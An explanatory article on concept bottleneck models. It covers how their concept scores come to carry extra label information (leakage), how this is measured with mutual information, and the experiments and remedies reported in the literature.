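# Concept bottleneck models: limiting extra information with mutual-information objectives, and what it costs in accuracy

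## Concepts, bottlenecks and mutual information

A concept bottleneck model is a machine-learning model that predicts in two stages. It first estimates a set of properties that people can name, called concepts, from an input such as a photograph. It then predicts the label from those estimates alone. For example, a model that grades arthritis from a knee x-ray would estimate whether there are bone spurs and how narrow the joint space is, then compute the grade from those numbers. This design is attractive because a radiologist can read the estimates, change any they disagree with and get a new grade.

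Named concepts rarely capture everything the input reveals about the label. Models are trained for accuracy, so they tend to pick up the missing information in other ways. Researchers disagree about whether to prevent this, allow it or build a separate channel for the extra information. Much of the disagreement is framed in terms of information theory, which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another.

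### Two networks in a row

In 2009, before concept bottleneck models had that name, two groups built systems that recognised faces and animals from named attributes. End-to-end neural networks, which predict the label directly from pixels, soon became more accurate than such systems. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues revived the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) with a method that works for almost any network. They resize one layer to have one unit per concept and add a loss that trains each unit to match its concept.

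Let X be the input, C the true concept labels (a list of k values) and Y the task label. The concept encoder g turns the input into predicted concept scores, Ĉ = g(X), and the label predictor f turns those scores into a prediction, f(Ĉ). Ĉ is called a bottleneck because the input affects the prediction only through it. Training requires examples that include x, c and y, but the trained model needs only x.

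For the knee task, Koh and colleagues used ten concepts that radiologists had graded, such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs in different parts of the joint. The label was a four-level severity score. The encoder was a standard image network, and the label predictor was a small three-layer network. For a second task, identifying bird species, the label predictor was a single linear layer.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" compared three ways of fitting the concept predictor and the label predictor. Let L_C be the loss for wrong concepts and L_Y the loss for a wrong label. All sums run over the training examples.

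- Independent training fits g by minimising Σ L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, fits f by minimising Σ L_Y(f(c), y). The label predictor learns from the true concepts, although in use it receives the encoder's estimates.
- Sequential training fits g in the same way, then fits f to the encoder's output by minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y). The label predictor can adapt to the encoder's habitual mistakes.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)], with λ greater than zero.

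The weight λ sets how heavily joint training penalizes concept errors. As λ approaches zero, the joint model becomes an ordinary end-to-end network, and as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. The task loss reaches the encoder only in joint training, so it is the only scheme in which learning to predict the label can change what a concept score represents. Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds because these values gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. Their models matched or slightly beat end-to-end networks on the knees but were two to seven percentage points less accurate on the birds.

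### Changing a concept by hand

An intervention replaces a predicted concept with its correct value and recomputes the label. For example, a hypothetical label predictor for knees might compute severity as 0.5 + 1.0 × (bone spur) + 1.5 × (joint narrowing).

1. The encoder processes an x-ray and outputs 0.9 for bone spur and 0.2 for narrowing.
2. The label predictor computes 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.7.
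3. A radiologist looks at the image, recognises the supposed spur as an artefact, and sets that score to 0.
4. The label predictor runs again on the edited scores and gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8.

The encoder does not run again, and the narrowing score does not change. Koh and colleagues had no radiologist for their experiments, so they simulated one by replacing predicted concept values with the true labels. They corrected one concept, then two, and so on, in an order they had fixed in advance using held-out data.

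Correcting a concept takes an extra step in classification, because the label predictor usually receives logits, unbounded numbers that the sigmoid function converts into probabilities. As Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so there is no obvious value to substitute. Koh and colleagues used the 5th percentile of each concept's logit over the training data for "absent" and the 95th for "present", a choice they called ad hoc. They also corrected related concepts together, reasoning that a person who can tell a wing's colour can settle every wing-colour concept in one answer.

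An intervention changes a number inside the model, not the knee itself, so correcting a wrong swelling score can improve the predicted arthritis grade even if swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, treats interventions not only as corrections but also as hints, with which an expert can tell the model about a bone spur before it has processed the image.

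The label predictor can receive soft or hard concepts. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the usual definitions, in which soft concepts are numbers between 0 and 1, and hard concepts are those numbers rounded to 0 or 1, with 0.5 rounded up. Rounding greatly reduces how much extra information the concepts can carry, and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. But Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, reserve "hard" for models with binary scores and independent training, and "soft" for jointly trained models that pass on probabilities. Papers that compare "hard" with "soft" may therefore be comparing training methods as well as rounding.

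### Counting in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a label Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, an outcome that is certain has 0 bits, and a choice among 200 equally likely bird species has log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y|C) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once C is known.

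Mutual information is the difference between the two, the amount by which knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(C;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|C) = Σ p(c,y) log₂ [p(c,y) / (p(c) p(y))].

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero only when the two variables are independent. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it measures any kind of dependence, not only linear dependence.

Conditional mutual information asks the same question of someone who already knows a third thing:

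I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C).

If X is the input, Y the label and C the true concepts, the conditional mutual information I(X;Y|C) measures how much information X still provides about Y once C is known. In a model built in stages, processing X cannot add information about Y, so concept scores Ĉ computed from X alone contain no more information about Y than X does: I(Ĉ;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

Suppose the input shows two independent fair coin flips, C and U. Only C is named and annotated as a concept. The task label is Y = 2C + U, which has four equally likely values.

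| C | U | Y | A best guess from C alone | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | no |

Four equally likely labels make H(Y) = 2 bits. Knowing C narrows the label to two equally likely values, so H(Y|C) = 1 bit and I(C;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Knowing the whole input leaves no uncertainty, so I(Y;X|C) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A predictor whose only input is C is right half the time, and a larger network or more data will not improve that. If the encoder gets C wrong, an intervention that corrects it restores the right pair of labels, but the predictor still has only a 50% chance of choosing the right label from that pair.

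### When the concepts are enough

A concept set is complete when I(Y;X|C) = 0, meaning that once the true concepts C are known, the input X gives no further information about the label Y. Almudévar and colleagues describe a set as incomplete when p(y|c) differs from p(y|c,x). Even with a complete set, the label may remain uncertain, because the input itself may not determine it. Completeness is also a property of the true concepts, so a model with a complete concept set can still fail because its estimates Ĉ are poor.

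Incomplete concept sets are easy to find. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that predicts concepts such as tumour grade from a local biopsy and uses them to recommend cancer treatment. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment depends on the rest of the body, which no concept drawn from the biopsy describes. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incompleteness is normal in real data sets, because annotating many concepts on every example is expensive and it is hard to know beforehand which concepts a future task will need.

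One response has been to use language models to generate the concepts and other pretrained models to label them. Espinosa Zarlenga observes that the resulting models are still less accurate than opaque networks, and infers that their concept sets lack information. The gap suggests this but doesn't establish it, because a model can also be less accurate when its concepts are sufficient but it estimates them badly. The stronger objection seems to be practical, because these pipelines need concepts that can be put into words and pretrained models that cover the specialised field.

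Most experiments in this literature use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Each photograph is labelled with 312 yes-or-no attributes for features such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a bird expert, labelled each photograph, and the labels are noisy; some workers marked a belly as red where others marked it as rufous. Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by taking a majority vote within each species and giving every photograph of that species the same labels. If more than half of the crow photographs have "black wings", for example, every crow gets black wings. They then dropped the attributes that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112 concepts.

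After the vote, all photographs of a species share one list of concept labels. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, note that each species' list is also unique. The true concepts therefore nearly determine the species, H(Y|C) is close to zero, and CUB's full set of 112 concepts counts as complete, or nearly so. But this completeness is a product of the voting, which gives a photograph the label "black wings" even when the wings are out of sight, because the label applies to the whole species.

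Saralajew and colleagues used the original annotations to measure how much difference this makes. The voted labels agree with the photograph's annotation on only about 82% of image–concept pairs, and on about 84% when only the annotators' most confident answers count. When they trained classifiers to name the species from the per-image annotations alone, the best reached 37.5% accuracy, where chance is 0.5%. They do not treat that figure as a ceiling, because annotators' mistakes lower it and a photograph can show finer gradations than yes or no. Even so, the same 112 attributes form a nearly complete concept set for these birds under the voted labels but a badly incomplete one under the per-image annotations.

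Saralajew and colleagues also argue from their audit that an encoder reporting only what each photograph shows would match the voted labels about 82% of the time. Because the encoders of Koh and colleagues matched them about 97% of the time, they conclude that the excess must come from recognising the species and filling in its typical attributes. The 82% figure may be somewhat low, since an accurate encoder would agree with the vote wherever the lone annotator was wrong and the vote was right. But annotator error seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because hidden wings and legs are common and restricting the comparison to confident answers barely raises the agreement.

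Researchers who want a plainly incomplete version of CUB usually delete concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiments keep 22 of them.

### The information bottleneck

Mutual information can also serve as a training objective. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, wanted to say precisely what it means to summarise a signal while keeping only what matters. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound recording and loses none of the words. Whether it loses anything that matters depends on the purpose, and a transcript is useless for recognising the speaker's voice. Their solution was to let a second variable define relevance. Write Z for the summary of an input X, and Y for the variable of interest. The information bottleneck chooses Z to minimise

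I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y).

The first term penalizes each bit the summary keeps about the input, and the second rewards each bit it keeps about Y, weighted by β. When β = 0, the best summary maps every input to the same point. As β grows, the summary becomes arbitrarily detailed.

Tishby and colleagues gave an iterative algorithm for finding such summaries, but it assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known, and it does not scale to neural networks. Computing I(Z;Y) requires the probability of each label given the summary, which means averaging over every input that could have produced that summary. Computing I(Z;X) requires the overall distribution of summaries, which means averaging over all inputs. Exact answers are feasible when the variables are all discrete or all jointly Gaussian, but photographs don't meet either condition.

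*Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) avoids this problem with two substitutions. It also moves β to the compression term, maximising I(Z;Y) − β I(Z;X), so a large β means heavy compression, whereas in Tishby's notation it means fine detail. Papers on concept models use both conventions, so a reader comparing values of β has to check which one each paper uses.

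For the unknown probability of the label given the summary, Alemi and colleagues put in a second neural network, q(y|z). For the unknown distribution of summaries they put in a fixed simple one, r(z), for instance a standard Gaussian. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, can never be negative. Each substitution therefore errs in a known direction:

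I(Z;Y) ≥ E[log q(y|z)] + H(Y)

I(Z;X) ≤ E[KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))].

Here E stands for the average over the data and the summaries, and p(z|x) is the encoder, which outputs a probability distribution for each input and not a single point. The entropy H(Y) is a fact about the data that training cannot change, so it drops out. What remains is a loss to minimise, averaged over the training examples:

−E[log q(y|z)] + β KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

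The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier. The second penalizes the encoder for making its output depend on the input x, and is zero if the encoder ignores x and always produces r(z).

Gradients do not pass through a random draw, so the encoder outputs a mean μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The summary is then z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where ε is noise from a fixed Gaussian. Because this noise does not depend on the network's weights, ordinary gradient descent works.

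Alemi and colleagues tried the loss on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Test error fell from 1.38% for the plain network to 1.13%, with the best results where the bound on I(Z;X) lay between roughly 10 and 100 bits. Error rose sharply once β exceeded about 0.01, because the summary then held less than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, about the image, too little to tell ten digits apart. The gain is small, and they did not emphasize it. For concept models, the more important caution is that the KL term is only an upper bound on I(Z;X). Lowering it limits how much information about the image the summary can hold, but its value is not a measurement of the amount actually there.

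In the two-bit example, the choice of target determines whether the objective favours the named bit C over the unnamed bit U. With Y as the target, Alemi's form of the objective becomes (1 − β) I(Z;X), because Y is just another way of writing the input and so I(Z;Y) equals I(Z;X). The best summary then keeps both bits when β is below 1 and neither when β is above 1, so the objective doesn't favour either bit. With C as the target, a summary that keeps only C scores 1 − β and one that keeps both bits scores 1 − 2β, so any β between 0 and 1 retains C and discards U.

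Proposals for concept models differ in which information they penalise. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) penalise I(X;Ĉ), all the information the concept scores contain about the input, while rewarding the information they contain about the label. For each concept j, Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(Ĉⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the information its score contains about the input beyond the concept's true value. If the single score in the example carried both bits, the first penalty would apply to 2 bits and the second to 1 bit. If the score carried only C, they would apply to 1 bit and 0 bits.

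### What to do about the missing bit

A designer whose concepts leave out U can accept the loss. The model then uses only named concepts, and in the example it is wrong half the time.

Another option is to add U to the named concepts and have annotators label it, which makes the concept set complete and removes the problem. But someone first has to work out that U exists and matters, and then pay for the labels.

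The designer can also let the concept scores carry U. A soft score is a real number, so it can easily encode a second bit alongside the first. The concept embedding model, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, can carry much more because it represents each concept as a vector. The encoder produces one vector for "present" and one for "absent", mixes them in proportion to the concept's score, and passes the mixture to the label predictor. An intervention sets the score to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors, and that vector may encode much more than the concept. Researchers call this extra information leakage.

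The designer can instead add a residual, R, which is a separate, unlabelled channel from the input to the label predictor. The predictor then computes f(Ĉ, R). Models with a block of unlabelled units beside the concept scores are called hybrid concept bottleneck models. The residual should supply the information about the label that the concepts lack. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) states this requirement as I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C). In the example, R = U meets it, with 1 bit on each side, but so does a residual that copies the entire input. The label predictor still needs Ĉ for the other bit when R = U, but it can ignore Ĉ when R is a full copy, and correcting a concept may then have no effect on the predicted label. Koh and colleagues noted this danger in 2020 and suggested regularising the residual channel, or training it against an adversary,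 to keep it from duplicating the concepts.

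## How concept scores come to carry extra information

In the two-bit example, C is a named concept, U is not, and the label is Y = 2C + U. Suppose the encoder outputs a single number, which is one of these four values between 0 and 1.

| C | U | Y | Score Ĉ | Score rounded at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 |

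Every rounded score equals C, so concept accuracy is 100%. But each unrounded score occurs with only one label, so a label predictor given that score is always right, while one given C is right half the time. I(Ĉ;Y) is 2 bits and I(C;Y) is 1 bit, and the extra bit is leakage. Concept accuracy cannot detect it because rounding removes the differences that carry it. AUC is a finer measure, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than one without it, but it is also perfect here because 0.6 and 0.9 both exceed 0.1 and 0.4.

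The concept loss penalises these scores, by 0.31 on average with the usual cross-entropy, and so pushes them towards 0 and 1. But scores of 0.001, 0.002, 0.998 and 0.999 still identify all four labels, with an average loss of about 0.0015. The loss is small because each score is close to its correct value, yet the tiny differences between scores are enough to encode U.

Parisini and colleagues trained models on two binary concepts and a label that is 1 when either concept is 1. A soft model with λ = 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy as a hard model, but its scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and the label. At λ = 0.01, those scores were distributed more like the label than like the first concept.

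### The experiments of 2021

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested the bottleneck by narrowing it to one concept. It used the knee x-rays and ten concepts of Koh and colleagues, with a separate model trained for each concept. A predictor that received the concept's true value had a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80 on the severity score, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with a single concept score had errors of 0.44 to 0.50. The joint model that used all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so the best single score was almost as useful for predicting severity as ten scores together.

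Sequential and independent models stayed much closer to the true-concept predictor. Margeloiu and colleagues reasoned that training an encoder only on concepts does not push it to learn about the label, and suggested that independent training might be the only scheme that works as intended.

Soon afterwards, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed that extra information also leaks into concept scores under sequential training. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, and a predictor given the true concept labels could only guess. The label predictor still learned to predict parity from the encoder's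 two soft scores.

The predictor was right 69% of the time. Being right that often about a balanced yes-or-no label requires at least 0.11 bits of information about the label, and here all of that is leakage. This is a small part of the label's one bit, but it leaked even though the concept scores weren't trained on the task.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a more general version of the test, which shuffles the concept labels among the images and then retrains the model. The shuffled labels keep their statistics but are unrelated to the image and its class label. The paper's leakage tests found no sign of leakage in its own design, but strong leakage in a label-free model, which uses no human concept annotations. That model leaked because its label predictor could extract class information from the continuous concept scores.

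### Soft scores as a projection

The last layer of a concept encoder typically computes a weighted sum of its inputs, wᵀx, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function σ. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a projection, where wᵀx is the position of the point x along the direction w. The soft score σ(wᵀx) preserves the point's distance from the decision boundary, and therefore some information about how the data are arranged, whereas rounding the score to 0 or 1 preserves only which side of the boundary the point is on.

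They built a data set that makes this easy to see. Its points form four clusters in a plane, centred at (−1, −2), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (−1, 2). The concept is 1 for the upper two clusters. The label is 0, 1, 0 and 1 in that order, so knowing the concept does not help to predict the label. An encoder that learns only the concept will separate the upper clusters from the lower ones. If w points straight up and has length 1, the four centres get scores of 0.12, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.88, and the label can be read from them as in the two-bit example.

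Lockhart and colleagues predicted each point's label from the points with the most similar scores. Accuracy was 86% with soft scores and 50% with rounded ones. When they set the concept to 0 for every point, as in the digit experiment, accuracy was 98% with soft scores and 47% with rounded ones. In their own version of the digit task, with 3 and 4 as the missing digits, it was 67% with soft scores and 51% with rounded ones.

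How much information leaks this way depends on whether the label varies along w. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment, the scores for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' position along the direction in which they vary most, and that position alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. With more concepts, the scores cover more directions and so retain more of the input. Mahinpei and colleagues tested this with meaningless concepts, each defined by which side of a random plane through pixel space an image falls on. The task was again to predict parity, with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7.

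| Random concepts | Accuracy from binary concepts | Accuracy from soft scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is leakage, and it grows from 3 to 14 percentage points. Accuracy above 50% from binary concepts is not leakage in itself, because even a meaningless concept can correlate with parity. A network given all the pixels reaches 99%.

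The output function also affects how much extra information the scores carry. On another artificial data set, Mahinpei and colleagues found that true concept labels predicted the task with 74.5% accuracy. Scores from sequentially trained models predicted it with 95.9% accuracy when the output was linear and 89.5% when it was a sigmoid, which distorts the data more. The accuracy of a soft model is therefore poor evidence that its concepts are relevant to the task.

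Some of this extra information is legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which the concept is impossible to determine when the label is 0 and easy to determine when the label is 1. A correct concept probability is therefore near 0.5 when the label is 0 and near 0 or 1 when the label is 1, so it reveals the label. Soft scores predicted the label with 99.7% accuracy, and rounded scores with 52%. If leakage means any information beyond the true concept label, even a perfectly calibrated encoder can leak.

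### Where the encoder looks

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which shade each pixel by how strongly it affects an output, to check whether concept predictions depend on the right part of the image. In both independent and joint models, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports similar mismatches, and cases in which a model makes predictions about a body part not shown in the photograph.

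These maps are weak evidence on their own, and Margeloiu and colleagues warned that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. Saralajew and colleagues avoided this problem with an encoder that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace every score to its source. When they trained it on the voted CUB labels, the patch was close to the right place for 80% of the head concepts they checked but only 18% of the body concepts. The encoder often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. With per-image labels, the figures were 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, so the voted labels, which reward recognising the species from any part of the bird, seem to cause much of this reliance on the head.

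A concept score can be computed from the wrong part of an image without leaking extra information. For example, a wing-colour score computed from the bird's head could match the label exactly and carry nothing else. But if the encoder works by recognising the species, a soft score can pass on information about the species. In a comparison by Saralajew and colleagues, a simple classifier could recover the species from the concept scores 72% of the time when the encoder received the whole bird and 43% when it received only patches. The two encoders differed in other ways, so the field of view may not explain the whole gap.

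### Leakage about the label and about other concepts

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a score contains more information about the label than its true concept does (I(Ĉᵢ;Y) > I(Cᵢ;Y)). In interconcept leakage, a score contains too much information about another concept. Espinosa Zarlenga writes this as I(Ĉᵢ;Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ;Cⱼ), while Parisini and colleagues compare the predicted scores with each other.

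A single score can carry extra information about both another concept and the label. If annotators labelled U as a second concept in the two-bit example, the four-valued score for C would carry one bit about U, although C itself carries none. That bit would also be information about the label.

Mahinpei and colleagues found both kinds of extra information in an experiment with three independent yes-or-no concepts and a label that is 1 when at least two are true. Even with all three concepts labelled, each score predicted the other two concepts with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.67, where 0.5 means no information. They then removed the third concept. The remaining two determine the label when they agree, but when they differ it has to be guessed, so using them alone gives 75% accuracy and an AUC of 0.875. The jointly trained model exceeded 90% accuracy and reached an AUC of 0.999, and each of its two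 scores predicted the missing concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

Adding an unlabelled third unit did not fix this. The unit did not reliably learn the missing concept, which the two labelled scores still predicted with an AUC of almost 0.7. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concept whitening, a method that removes correlations between concept representations, and could still predict each concept from the representations of the others. One reason is that uncorrelated variables can still have high mutual information.

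Parisini and colleagues consider concepts-task leakage the more important kind because it directly raises task accuracy. Interconcept leakage may help by giving the label predictor a second source of information about a concept that the encoder got wrong.

### Four causes

Parisini and colleagues varied the design of jointly trained models and measured both kinds of leakage with scores based on mutual information. They used three artificial data sets, CUB, and a set of skin-lesion images.

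The first cause they tested was weak concept supervision. Leakage fell as they raised λ, the weight on the concept loss, but it levelled off above zero. Raising λ too far did harm. On one artificial data set, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy once λ reached 10, and on another, leakage rose again. The arithmetic of the four scores would suggest that leakage would level off above zero, since the concept loss can become very small while the scores still differ. Saralajew and colleagues saw the reverse trade-off when they added a task loss to their patch-based encoder. The species accuracy recoverable from its scores rose from 43% to 55%, and concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

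Leakage also depends on whether the model passes on concept scores as logits or probabilities. A logit can take any value, which is more freedom than is needed to represent a yes-or-no concept. When λ was low, both kinds of model leaked heavily. Raising λ reduced leakage less in models that passed on logits than in models that passed on probabilities, and the logit models had a higher leakage floor.

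To test incomplete concept sets, Parisini and colleagues deleted between a third and four-fifths of the concepts in each data set. This lowered the accuracy of a predictor trained on the true concepts from about 100% to between 66% and 84%. Leakage rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of data set and λ. Models trained at low λ stayed about as accurate as those with every concept, because leakage compensated for the missing concepts, but accuracy dropped at high λ.

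The last cause is a label predictor too simple to represent the true rule. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the true concept values can express this rule, but the encoder can distort its scores so that a weighted sum of them predicts the label.

| True concepts | Scores | Sum | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
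| 0, 1 | 0.4, 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, and a linear predictor that outputs 1 when the sum exceeds 1.3 is always correct. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when the predictor was too simple in 7 of 9 combinations, all on artificial data, because a linear predictor was already nearly perfect on the true concepts of the two real data sets.

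Training does not always find such a solution. In *Concept Embedding Models* (2022), Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues trained a linear predictor jointly with soft scores on this rule, and it reached only 51% accuracy.

An incomplete concept set and too simple a predictor produce similar symptoms, but designers can tell them apart before training the full model. Parisini and colleagues recommend fitting increasingly flexible predictors on the true concepts. If a flexible predictor succeeds where a linear one fails, the linear one was too simple. If none succeeds, the concepts are probably incomplete.

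### Why concept embedding models have more room

For each concept, a small layer in a concept embedding model reads the "present" vector v⁺ and the "absent" vector v⁻ and outputs the concept score ĉ, a probability. The label predictor receives only the mixture of the two vectors,

v = ĉ v⁺ + (1 − ĉ) v⁻.

The concept loss applies only to ĉ, so, as Parisini and colleagues point out, the vectors can hold any amount of other information as long as ĉ can still be computed from them. In the two-bit example, both vectors could be (C, U). The layer would compute a correct score from the first entry, and the label predictor would receive U in the second. A single score has to move at least slightly away from 0 or 1 to carry U, but a vector can carry it without increasing the concept loss. Vectors also have much more room for extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used 16 numbers per concept,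 so with CUB's 112 concepts the label predictor received 1,792 numbers instead of 112.

One artificial task shows how concept representations can carry extra information. Each example has two hidden arrows pointing in random directions, and the label is whether they are less than 90 degrees apart. The two concepts record which side of a fixed line each arrow falls on. The best possible rule based on the true concepts is right 75% of the time. The concept embedding model was right 97% of the time, so its vectors must have carried information that the concepts lack. A model with soft scores was right 48% of the time, partly because its linear predictor could not express the 75% rule.

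On CUB, concept embedding models reached about 77% accuracy whether they trained on all 112 concepts or on a random 28. Saralajew and colleagues located the extra information by training simple classifiers on different parts of such a model. With the voted labels, the full model reached 76.9% accuracy, a classifier trained only on the concept scores reached 69.7%, and one trained on the vectors reached 75.0%. With per-image labels, the full model reached 67.5%, the score classifier 52.2%, and the vector classifier 68.6%.

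*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports about twice as much leakage of both kinds in a concept embedding model as in an ordinary concept bottleneck model, but this result comes from a single training run.

Parisini and colleagues found that as they strengthened concept supervision by raising λ, leakage in the concept scores fell but the vectors held more information about other concepts. A training technique that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call RandInt can add another kind of leakage. It randomly replaces ĉ with the true concept value during training to prepare the model for interventions. The vector that matches the true value may then come to hold more information about the label than the other vector does. Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage and found it in two of their five data sets.

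Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues see the richness of the vectors as a strength. They trained a model on 28 of CUB's concepts and used its vectors to predict the other 84 with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 91.8% for a hybrid model of the same size. They interpreted this as evidence that the vectors are more interpretable. Under Parisini and colleagues' definitions, the result is at least partly leakage, because the vectors hold information about concepts they do not represent.

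## The case for removing everything but the concepts

Researchers who want to eliminate leakage argue that a concept score should contain information only about its concept. If it contains more, they say, a reader misunderstands what the prediction is based on, and anyone who changes the score also changes other information they can't see.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, illustrate the misreading with an animal classifier that has the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts cannot separate them. But the encoder can score fur slightly above tail for cats and slightly below it for dogs, and the label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the scores. Someone who sees 0.93 for fur and 0.91 for tail will conclude that the animal has fur and a tail, without suspecting that the model chose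 "cat" because the fur score was higher. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, add that a leaky score can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present.

In the two-bit example, confirming a correct concept can make the label prediction wrong. The four images have scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9 for the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the label predictor picks the label whose usual score is nearest. An image with C = 1 and U = 0 has a score of 0.6 and gets the correct label, 2. If a user confirms that the concept is present and sets the score to 1, the nearest usual score becomes 0.9 and the prediction changes to 3. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes the same worry in general terms, that a correction may move the model's internal representation in a direction the person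 did not intend.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless, but lists safety among the objections to leakage. Leaked information may reflect a coincidence in the training data, and corrections may stop working when the model is used on a different kind of data. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that all neural networks are prone to such shortcuts, so this is not a reason to single out concept models. That seems fair, although people choose concept models partly because they hope to notice shortcuts.

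### Passing on only yes or no

The simplest remedy is to stop the label predictor from seeing anything but yes or no. The hard models of Havasi and colleagues use independent training and do not round the encoder's probabilities. They treat each probability as the chance that the concept is present, draw many complete lists of yes-or-no concepts, run the label predictor on each list, and average the results:

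p(y|x) = average of p(y|c) over lists c drawn from p(c|x).

With 22 or 112 concepts there are too many possible lists to try them all, so they drew 200 for each prediction.

In the two-bit example, a label predictor trained on the true C gives labels 0 and 1 probability one half each when C = 0, and labels 2 and 3 one half each when C = 1. For the image with a score of 0.4, the average is 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2. For the image with a score of 0.1, it is 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. The encoder's confidence still affects the answer, but labels 0 and 1 always tie, so the predictor cannot use the gap between 0.1 and 0.4 to work out U.

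Hard models had a reputation for low accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues gave two reasons for it. One is an incomplete concept set, for which they proposed an additional channel of unnamed yes-or-no concepts. The other is that an ordinary encoder predicts each concept separately. Suppose every animal has either fur or scales, never both, and an image is too blurred to show which. An encoder that gives each a probability of 0.5 implies a 25% chance of both and a 25% chance of neither. A soft label predictor can learn what the pair (0.5, 0.5) means, but a hard one receives a list of concepts drawn from those probabilities, and half of these lists describe impossible animals.

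### Predicting concepts in sequence

Their solution was an autoregressive encoder, which predicts the concepts in a fixed order and uses each answer in predicting the next:

p(c|x) = p(c₁|x) × p(c₂|x, c₁) × … × p(cₖ|x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁).

For the blurred animal, the encoder draws "fur" with probability 0.5. The probability of scales then drops to 0 if the encoder drew "fur" and rises to 1 if it didn't.

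Interventions need more care in such a model, because a person may correct a late concept that affects how likely an earlier one is. Havasi and colleagues draw lists of concept values in the usual order, put in the corrected values, and weight each list by the probability the encoder assigned to those values given the concepts before them. If someone confirms that the animal has scales, every list that began with fur gets a weight of 0, so the correction also rules out fur.

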